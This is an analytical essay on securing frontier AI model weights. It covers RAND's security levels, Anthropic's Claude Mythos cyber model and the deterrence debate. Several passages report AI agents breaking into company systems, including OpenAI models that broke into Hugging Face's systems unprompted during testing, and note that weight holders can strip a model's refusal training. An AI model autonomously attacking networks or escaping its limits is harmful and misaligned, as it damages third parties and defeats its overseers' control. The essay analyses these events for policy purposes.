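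| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The treaty also set a separate limit of 740 armored bridge-laying vehicles in active units for each side. In his 2018 talk *Confining the military to defense as a route to disarmament*, von Hippel puts the further cuts at 13,000 tanks for the Warsaw Pact and 4,000 for NATO.

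Four of the treaty's five main categories closely match the October 1987 letter, as does the principle of equal ceilings below existing levels. Equal ceilings do not guarantee mutual defensive superiority, but the treaty moved toward it by limiting the equipment most useful for an offensive but not mines, fortifications or infantry anti-tank weapons. It also met the criterion of reciprocity, since both alliances accepted the same limits.

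The treaty required its members to exchange detailed figures, admit inspectors, and destroy or convert surplus equipment under observation. These rules provided the verification that the unilateral cuts had lacked, but they applied only west of the Urals. In 1989 the National Intelligence Council had already seen signs that Moscow planned to store many of its tanks further east.

### Money, politics and ideas

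Economic pressure is the strongest rival explanation for the cuts. Gorbachev told the Politburo in November 1988 that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much as the US on its military, and that his economic reforms would fail if the army stayed as it was. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said living standards could not rise without cuts. The National Intelligence Council called the economic agenda "an overriding consideration", and Knight agrees that the wish to spend less came first.

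The Soviet need for money explains the size of the cuts better than the choice of which forces to cut. A government that only wanted savings could have sent soldiers home from everywhere and left the tank divisions in East Germany for last. Soviet generals had their own reason to rethink those divisions, because cheap anti-tank weapons had been making heavy armor more vulnerable since the 1970s, and they were coming to favor more infantry and artillery at the front. Yet according to the National Intelligence Council, they kept planning to expand their tank forces until Gorbachev's speech, so military reasoning may have made the cuts easier to accept but did not produce them.

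Political change in Moscow explains why anyone there listened to the Western research. The political scientist Jack Snyder observed in 1988 that the military had lost its powerful place in the ruling coalition, and that Gorbachev believed restraint and concessions could defuse American hostility. Thomas Risse-Kappen, in *Ideas do not float freely* (1994), points out that even civilian experts in the Soviet Union had been hostile to the West European debate, and that their writing grew more sympathetic only after Gorbachev took power. He argues that theories based on state power or on liberal politics cannot account for the specific content of the new Soviet policy. In his view, ideas affect policy when domestic institutions provide a channel for them and powerful people want them, so the change of leadership and the Western research both mattered.

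The collapse of the Warsaw Pact could not have caused the announcement, since the Berlin Wall fell eleven months later. Fear of a collapse may have played a part, because Gorbachev warned the Politburo that Soviet troops might one day be driven out of Hungary. Von Hippel thinks the influence ran mainly from the cuts to the collapse, because the cuts helped the Soviet allies leave by making it clear that Moscow would not use force to keep them.

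Even the source of the ideas is uncertain. Kokoshin and General Valentin Larionov revived the work of Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet general who had argued for defensive strategies in the 1920s. Knight considers this politically shrewd, since officers would sooner listen to a Russian than to a German, but Svechin may also have influenced the two men directly. The proposal to make cuts unilaterally also has several possible sources. Unterseher favored unilateral steps, and an American group that included von Hippel suggested withdrawing 1,000 tanks. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov recommended a unilateral tank cut in June 1988, largely to impress European opinion and speed up talks with the next US president.

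Gorbachev cut Soviet forces for financial and political reasons, but the evidence suggests that Western research on non-offensive defense had some influence on which forces he cut and how he described the cuts.

### Why the debate faded

The main problem that NOD addressed disappeared within three years of the speech. Germany reunited in 1990, and the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union both dissolved in 1991. The CFE Treaty had balanced two alliances, one of which no longer existed by the time the treaty took effect. Western governments turned to operations far from home, which needed the long-range transport and mobile units that NOD would have given up. Knight argues that leaders rarely adopt unfamiliar ideas while they can get by with what they have. This also explains why NOD lost influence, since NATO could manage without it after 1991. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty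 in 2007 and left in 2023, after invading Ukraine.

### Counting tanks and counting files

Tanks suited this kind of agreement because they are large, slow to move and countable, since each can be in only one place at a time. Analysts could see tanks leave their garrisons and tell a T-64 from a T-80, and bringing thousands back would have taken long enough for NATO to notice. Even so, the National Intelligence Council lost track of most of the 1,600 or so older tanks that had left units in the western Soviet Union.

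Model weights have none of these features to a useful degree. An inspector who finds one copy learns nothing about how many others exist, and watching a lab delete a file does not prove that it was the last copy. A person can carry the weights on portable storage devices or send them to another continent over a fast connection. A lab can slow the transfer by restricting its outgoing traffic, but a foreign government cannot see whether it has done so.

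Inspectors can sometimes detect small, hidden objects. In July 1989 Soviet scientists flew a neutron detector past one of their own cruisers by helicopter and found a warhead on board, although the US had long argued that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles at sea from conventional ones. Von Hippel reports that the method worked at distances of up to 70 meters. It relied on the neutrons that plutonium emits, whereas stored model weights emit nothing that would distinguish them from other files.

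The computers that train and run large models are more like tanks. They fill buildings, use a lot of electricity and take time to install, so inspectors could count them. But running one stolen copy of a model takes far fewer machines than training it did, so a count accurate enough to reveal a new training center could easily miss them.

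## RAND's five security levels for model weights

A foreign government can't count the copies of a file, so the protection of model weights depends on how the lab runs its machines, buildings and staff. The common standard for assessing that protection comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security officials. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, estimated which methods of theft each class could carry out, and listed the measures a lab would need to stop them.

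| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storage on servers only, never on laptops; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | A few central copies, restricted access, background checks |
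| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, armed guards |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The leading states can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but they reserve their full effort for a handful of targets. Nevo and colleagues say that a system at SL4 can likely stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

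The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to tampered equipment, break-ins, bribery and extortion. Attackers have used the vast majority of them in real operations. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for capable states.

Good security against one method of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A lab that encrypts its main copy perfectly can still lose the weights through a second copy on a less secure server. Labs therefore need several layers of defense, each of which should hold if all the others fail. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a capable state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

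The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The higher levels are based more on judgment than on any record of attacks they have stopped.

### From a scale to building plans

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that no lab could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's first draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Unlike the original scale, their draft also protects a lab's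 research and its models' inputs and outputs, and it guards against sabotage as well as theft.

RAND has since revised its verdict for data centers that only run models a lab has already trained. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such a facility can be built to SL5 today with proven technology. The design relies on strict partitions and on data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It is still a design, and RAND urges others to start on prototypes. It would help a government that wants to run one model safely more than it would help a lab that trains new models every few months.

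A second extension, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies five similar levels to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 ways to steal it. Someone can give away an insight in a brief conversation, but weights are too large for that, so protecting know-how means controlling people more than machines.

### The main measures

At SL3 a lab reduces copies and access points by keeping its weights in a few central locations and preventing researchers from making their own copies. Even authorized staff work through software that returns the model's answers but not its weights. Nevo and colleagues suggest that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 should have direct access in an isolated room, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some experts wanted far fewer people to have access, while others thought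 such cuts were unnecessary or unworkable.

*Limits on outgoing data.* A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a lab can cap outgoing data at a level that allows normal use but makes copying the weights very slow. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, calls weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. At SL4 the cap is physical, such as a low-capacity cable, and might let out data equal to 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

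However, a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work well if each weight takes up 4 bits instead of 16, and a quarter of the weights may be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. Together, these reductions would shrink a model that fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight to 62.5 GB. The table applies three limits from the RAND report to this example.

| Limit | Data out per year | Time to copy the whole model | Time to copy the reduced version |
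|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 400 kilobytes per hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 18 years |
| 5 percent of the weights per year | 50 GB | 20 years | 15 months |
| 50 researchers, 1 GB each per month | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 weeks |

The third limit works well against one disloyal researcher, who would need more than five years to steal even the reduced version, but badly against an intruder who controls all 50 accounts. Nevo and colleagues therefore advise labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. Their experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping theft.

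*Confidential computing.* A model has to be decrypted to run, which normally exposes the weights to anyone who controls the server. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed part of the processor that runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks on the chip. An attacker who controls the server might also combine several permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights.

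At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The task force's draft adds a smaller zone inside that network, the weight enclave, which can't extend beyond a single facility. Data that exceeds the enclave's output limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions could rule out training a model across several sites. Isolation also makes it hard to serve customers over the internet. Nevo and colleagues propose sealed devices that could run a model for customers but not output its weights, though in 2024 they knew of no existing version.

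*Shielded and guarded rooms.* Computers give off electromagnetic signals that a nearby spy can read. The draft calls for rooms with radio shielding, no wireless devices and, if possible, no windows. It also requires two authorized people to be present at all times.

Someone who modifies a chip at the factory can bypass every other protection. *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore calls for labs to X-ray and test critical parts, keep an inventory of suppliers, and encrypt each link between sites with devices from two companies.

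*Vetting and monitoring of staff.* SL3 already calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The task force's draft sorts staff into five tiers of trust. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the lab also interviews people in the top two tiers and their references. Depending on their tier, staff must also report foreign contacts and travel, limit outside jobs and accept restrictions after they leave. The lab closely watches people in the top tier whenever they use the most protected systems, and any critical operation on the weights requires at least two people.

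### Where the labs stand in late 2026

The labs' own commitments began in 2023 with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues noted that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. A separate RAND study questioned whether voluntary commitments are enough when competition rewards speed.

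The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. RAND's work on algorithmic insights is more cautious, saying only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Neither judgment is an audit, and outside assessors rarely see enough of a lab's internal information to confirm its level.

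Anthropic's defenses got an unplanned test in October 2026, when the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into the company's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), they entered through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research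 standards.

The intrusion suggests a weakness in an area that SL3 covers, since any supplier whose software can reach sensitive material is supposed to be as secure as the lab. It does not show that Anthropic's weights were within reach, because a lab can keep them on separate systems. But salary records and private messages would help a spy decide whom to bribe, blackmail or impersonate. RAND's scale ranks attackers by resources, so if AI agents allow a small company to do what once took a large team, each level will stop fewer attackers than it did in 2024.

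### Ten measures and the four questions

The table applies the tests of reach, separability, visibility and reciprocity to ten measures. The last column addresses the objection that labs can't reach the top levels without intelligence agencies. The answers are judgments, and those on reciprocity assume that a government mainly wants to keep models away from criminals and terrorists rather than copy its rival's models.

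| Measure | Acts only on the lab's own systems and staff? | Separate from attack? | Purpose visible abroad? | Acceptable from a rival? | Needs intelligence agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and access points | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Confidential computing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Isolated network | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Perhaps, for links between sites |
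| Shielded and guarded rooms | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Checks on hardware supply | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | For some parts |
| Vetting and monitoring by the lab | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| State vetting and counterintelligence | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Search for unknown software flaws | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Secrecy about the defenses | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |

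Like the hardware lock on a server, the first five measures act only inside the lab and do not increase its ability to attack. Checks on suppliers also involve other companies, some of them abroad. A country whose firms lose business because of these checks may see them as economic pressure.

The lab's vetting also covers employees' travel and friendships. Excluding citizens of a rival country would look hostile. Just Security instead recommends a plan that lets foreign staff keep working while the company controls which technology they can see. Companies in other sensitive industries have used such plans for decades.

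The search for unknown software flaws is the clearest case in which defense can't be separated from offense. SL4 includes a security team that can discover such flaws, and SL5 includes a dedicated group that looks for them continuously. A lab needs to find the flaws in its own software before an attacker does, but rivals often run the same software, so the lab could use what it finds to break into their systems. Promptly reporting every flaw to the software's maker protects everyone who uses the software, including rivals. If the lab instead keeps a flaw secret or passes it to an intelligence agency, it makes attacks easier, and nobody abroad can tell whether it has done this or reported the flaw.

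### What isolation hides

A shielded room on an isolated network keeps spies out, but it also conceals what the lab is doing there. SL4's recommendations include treating details of the security system as sensitive, which adds to the concealment. Rivals can still read the task force's public draft and build the same defenses, but they can't tell which labs have adopted it.

The problem is worst for the most advanced models. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a lab close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more doing research in-house than serving customers. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a commercial model by using it, but they can't test a model that is only used inside the lab. A foreign government would see a guarded site with a large power supply, but it would not know whether the lab was working on medicines or on tools for breaking into foreign networks.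 A cautious government would plan for the second possibility.

Concealment also makes good security less reassuring than it could be, because rival governments cannot see whether each other's labs are secure enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

Confidential computing offers a partial remedy. The company Irregular, which wrote a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, explains that the sealed part of a processor can produce cryptographic proof of which code it is running. Other parties can check this proof without seeing the weights. In principle, a lab could use this to show a foreign government that a given machine runs only an agreed program. But the proof covers only the machines the lab chooses to show, and it depends on keys that the manufacturer built into the chip. A Chinese inspector would therefore have to trust an American chip company, or an American inspector a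 Chinese one.

### How far labs need intelligence agencies

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that achieving all of SL5 would likely require help from the national security community. If so, a lab could get the best protection only by working with agencies that also steal foreign secrets, and a rival would have reason to regard the lab as part of the state. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to secure America's "strategic AI assets", covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Specialists from the US intelligence community took part even in the work on the task force's private standard, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

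The objection is weak for the engineering measures. A lab needs money and good engineers to reduce the number of copies of the weights, limit outgoing data or disconnect a network. Confidential computing depends on chip companies, which have to design the protections years in advance. The US government has published the specifications for the secure rooms it uses for classified work, and Nevo and colleagues say that a lab can follow them without official accreditation. But Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives any real assurance.

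The US National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft, but only the government and its contractors can get them. A lab that distrusts the commercial devices could keep all its work at one site or carry data between sites on encrypted drives, though this would slow its work. Private companies can use the government's Trusted Foundry program for securely made chips only if they hold government contracts. A lab can examine the parts it buys, but it cannot know which supplier a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated.

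The objection is strongest for vetting. A private investigator can check public records and interview old colleagues but has no access to secret files on foreign agents. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that labs may need government contracts, shared information or new laws. They rely partly on a substitute, the rule that two people must approve any critical operation on the weights, so a spy needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague. The rule makes undetected spies less dangerous but doesn't find them. Counterintelligence, which involves finding out which foreign agents are interested in the lab, is even harder to replace.

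Government help can come from civilian agencies as well as intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the public catalog of controls on which the task force built its draft. In July 2026, NIST held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from the same month, examines the security of AI data centers (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Civilian standards like these keep protection separate from espionage, but a lab can't use them to find out whether a particular applicant works for a foreign intelligence service.

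An agency's influence over a lab also depends on the form of its help. An agency that answers a lab's question about an applicant, and receives nothing in return, has less influence than one whose officers work inside the lab. Even the first arrangement requires the lab to tell the agency who will have access to its weights. Nevo and colleagues warn that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets within their own borders. In such a country, a list of the people with access would also help the agency steal the weights.

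## Claude Mythos and the problem of guarding a model that can also attack

RAND's security levels are the same for every model. A lab at SL4 gives the same protection to a model that writes advertisements and one that breaks into computers, but a rival government will care which one the lab has. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can break into computers. Anthropic has published enough about it to test whether protecting such a model can be purely defensive.

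### What Mythos could do

Most software contains flaws that its makers have not noticed. Someone who finds a flaw can report it for repair or write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human guidance, the model found nearly all the flaws that Anthropic describes in detail and wrote many of the exploits.

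OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it. The video software FFmpeg had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

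Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern in internal testing was that Claude Mythos could go from finding a flaw to carrying out a complete attack. They call this ability one of the primary reasons for the restricted release.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes an improvement over earlier models, with significant gains in multi-step simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. Those results date from April. In July, OpenAI models broke into a real company's systems without being told to.

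### Access for defenders first

Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and thought some of them would be less careful. It therefore decided against a general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

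The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reported in June 2026 that the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws through the project. By then about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries were taking part, including Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In October 2026 it expanded a program that lets security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access. The program covers the newer Mythos 5.1 and blocks fewer of participants' requests.

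All eleven launch partners were American, but the repairs also benefit people without access to the model. A corrected version of Linux protects a server in Shanghai as well as one in Seattle, and the US would be glad if a Chinese lab repaired shared software in the same way. The repairs therefore meet the criterion of reciprocity. However, Anthropic also wrote that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". The announcement as a whole fails the criterion because few Americans would be reassured if a Chinese company wrote the same about China and its allies.

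### A lock around a weapon

The case against calling the protection of Mythos defensive has four steps:

1. A lock on the weights is defensive in itself.
2. The model behind the lock can attack other people's networks.
3. The lock stops rivals from copying this ability and makes it harder for them to interfere with it.
4. A rival therefore has reason to see the lock as part of a weapon.

The armor on a tank is similar. It does nothing except protect the crew, yet it makes the tank better at attacking.

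The fact that Anthropic is a company with no army might not reassure a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that the US government can buy abilities from private companies, and has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military uses of AI. Rivals may also assume that companies have closer ties to the government than they do. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. The suspicion has some basis for Mythos, since The Next Web relays a report that Anthropic engineers have helped the US National Security Agency adapt the model, possibly for attacks on foreign networks.

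The inequality behind mutual defensive superiority helps show what such a model changes. Suppose the two countries with equal forces built for defense still each have a defense of 110 and an attack of 50, but the numbers now represent strength in computer networks. Suppose also that using a model like Mythos to attack adds 70 to a country's attack, and installing the model's repairs adds 40 to a country's defense. As before, the numbers are invented.

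| | A's defense | A's attack | B's defense | B's attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 110 | 50 | 110 | 50 | Neither can win by attacking |
| A has it and keeps the flaws secret | 110 | 120 | 110 | 50 | A can break into B's networks |
| A repairs only its own software | 150 | 120 | 110 | 50 | A can break into B's networks |
| A shares the repairs with B | 150 | 120 | 150 | 50 | Neither can win by attacking |
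| B steals the model and nobody repairs | 110 | 120 | 110 | 120 | Whoever attacks first wins |
| B steals the model and both repair | 150 | 120 | 150 | 120 | Neither can win by attacking |

The lock has no number of its own because it adds nothing to either country's attack or defense. It matters because it keeps B from copying or disabling the model. If A keeps the flaws secret, the lock prolongs B's exposure, but B has much less to fear from the lock if A shares its repairs.

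Even with shared repairs, B is safe only by a margin of 30, and it will believe it is in danger if it overestimates A's attack by more than a quarter. Attacks on networks are also less clear-cut than they appear in the table. An intruder may need only one machine whose owner has not installed the repair, so a stronger defense reduces the number of openings but rarely removes them all.

### How long the ability stays exclusive

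Guarding a model prevents rivals from copying it, but it can't stop them from developing the same ability independently. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5-Cyber, from Anthropic's U.S. competitor OpenAI, outperformed Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview, on key benchmarks.

China's progress is harder to judge. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. According to Axios, it matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. This does not show that it could write exploits as well as Mythos. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated in June that the US was six to nine months ahead. If that lead applied to hacking, China would have a model comparable to Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January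 2027.

Others disagreed about how far behind China was. Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality, while the head of one security company told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, warned that Chinese labs might have very good models they had not shown anyone.

Attackers may not need the best model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that weaker models have outperformed stronger ones when developers built them into systems designed to find flaws and write exploits. The security company Aisle reported in June that its AI tools beat Mythos in several tests. According to The Next Web, Google confirmed in May the first known case of criminals using an AI model to find an unknown flaw and then exploiting it in a real attack.

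Guarding any one model therefore seems to protect a lead of months rather than years. But if a lab guards each new model in turn, its country keeps the advantage for as long as the lab stays ahead.

### Repairs, thieves and limits on use

The simplest defense of guarding Claude Mythos is that the model repairs software. This holds if its owner reports every flaw promptly and the repairs reach the rival. Until they do, the owner knows about flaws in the rival's networks that the rival does not. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of many unrepaired flaws. These digital fingerprints reveal nothing now but will later let Anthropic prove what it knew. The hashes make it harder to hide those flaws permanently, but they cannot show that Anthropic knows of no others.

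Another reply is that theft adds attackers without removing any, because the owner keeps its own copy. A third country with a defense of 110 would face two governments able to break into its networks instead of one, and more attackers if the copy leaked to criminals. The reply is less convincing for B itself, which could use the stolen model to repair its own networks and would then be safer than before the theft. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, even list theft among the reasons why one country may never get far ahead. The reply therefore justifies securing the model against criminals and terrorists much better than it justifies securing it against B.

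The owner could also keep the lock and limit what the model may do. If A's model reliably refused to attack, A's attack would fall back to 50. The lock would help here by keeping the model from a thief, who could remove the limits. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The government could add rules on who may use a version without the limits, and publish any change to them.

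They also explain why such limits fall short of a guarantee. Developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably. A rival would have to verify that the models it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist, and both are very difficult. Anyone who holds the weights, including the model's owner, can easily undo the training that makes it refuse. Neighbors could have watched the spider-and-web army prepare to invade, but a lab can lift a model's limits without anyone abroad noticing.

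Limits can still help if the rival is already unsure of the threat. Patell and Guest point out that a government may doubt whether AI will give anyone decisive power, or whether the US would use it to destroy a rival. Several imperfect measures together might then be enough to keep that government from starting a preventive war.

### A Chinese model in an American company's defense

Limits on use can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face, which runs a large public collection of AI models and data, found in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and reached some internal data and credentials. A few days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing with some of the usual restrictions removed.

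Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting real attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. This also kept the credentials in the attack records from leaving the company.

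*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it needed to defend itself. Sherman says GLM-5.2 helped both detect the break-in and analyze it, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis afterwards.

The case is good evidence that a model developed in one country can improve security in another. Z.ai, a Chinese company, improved the security of Hugging Face, an American one, without any agreement between the two governments and probably without knowing it. This was possible only because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2. If it had kept the model on its own servers, Hugging Face would have had to send Z.ai the attack records and hope that Z.ai's safeguards didn't block them.

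Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures, and OpenAI has since admitted the company to a program that gives trusted defenders fuller access. Anthropic's tiers serve a similar purpose. Both systems depend on an American company deciding whom to trust, and a Chinese hospital under attack could hardly count on getting access.

The incident also exposed a limit of weight security. The OpenAI models did their damage while OpenAI was testing them, so even perfect protection against theft of the weights would not have protected Hugging Face.

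### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think that strong protection for AI projects could itself lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at almost every mental task. A government that expects a rival to build it first may fear for its survival. If each side can disable the other's project, neither can expect to win by racing ahead.

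The threats escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities, so that a rival has chances to back down. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the main tripwire is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Mythos alone would not trigger it, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the original MAIM paper also counts highly sophisticated cyberattack as a critical ability.

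MAIM turns the inequality of non-offensive defense around. Let P stand for how well a country protects its AI projects, and S for its ability to sabotage those of others. MAIM requires that

S(A) > P(B) and S(B) > P(A)

Hendrycks and colleagues compare protecting AI projects with missile defense. A country with a missile shield can attack without fearing retaliation, which is partly why the US and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to harden their data centers. They favor protecting weights against terrorists but not against superpowers, because the stronger protection would make escalation more likely. This roughly means stopping at SL3 on RAND's scale. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that a state that hardens its projects while refusing to negotiate reveals "belligerent intentions".

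But many protections against copying do little against sabotage, and vice versa. A limit on outgoing data stops a thief but doesn't protect a data center from a missile or a power cut. A lab could therefore protect its weights well and remain open to attack, as MAIM requires. Security conflicts more with MAIM at SL5, where isolated networks and armed guards also keep out saboteurs, and shielded rooms hide the progress that rivals want to watch. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that stealing weights is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. By that argument, every protection against theft conflicts with MAIM.

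### Whether stability needs weak protection

Critics doubt that MAIM would work even if every project stayed vulnerable. MIRI, a research institute that favors stopping development of smarter-than-human AI, argues that sabotage delays a project without defeating it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer can also restart training from a saved copy. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

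Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable and traceable, whereas AI advances in small steps and in secret. Attacks on data centers might fail, and the threat of retaliation could deter them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise concludes that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM gives governments a reason to act on what little they can see.

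Mazarr of RAND draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Deterrence was stable because each side protected its nuclear forces well enough to be sure that a first strike could not disarm it. A regime of mutual sabotage would make first strikes routine. Mazarr wants both countries to harden and disperse their AI projects and to promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making AI projects more resilient. Both proposals are close to non-offensive defense, although neither is presented that way.

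The change from weak to strong protection may be the most dangerous part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects could resist hacking and sabotage, a rival determined to stop them could threaten only missile strikes. Mazarr's answer depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, as he expects, so that a rival never reaches a single moment when it must either attack or lose everything. If he is wrong, a rival could see reason to attack a well-protected project before its owner finishes it.

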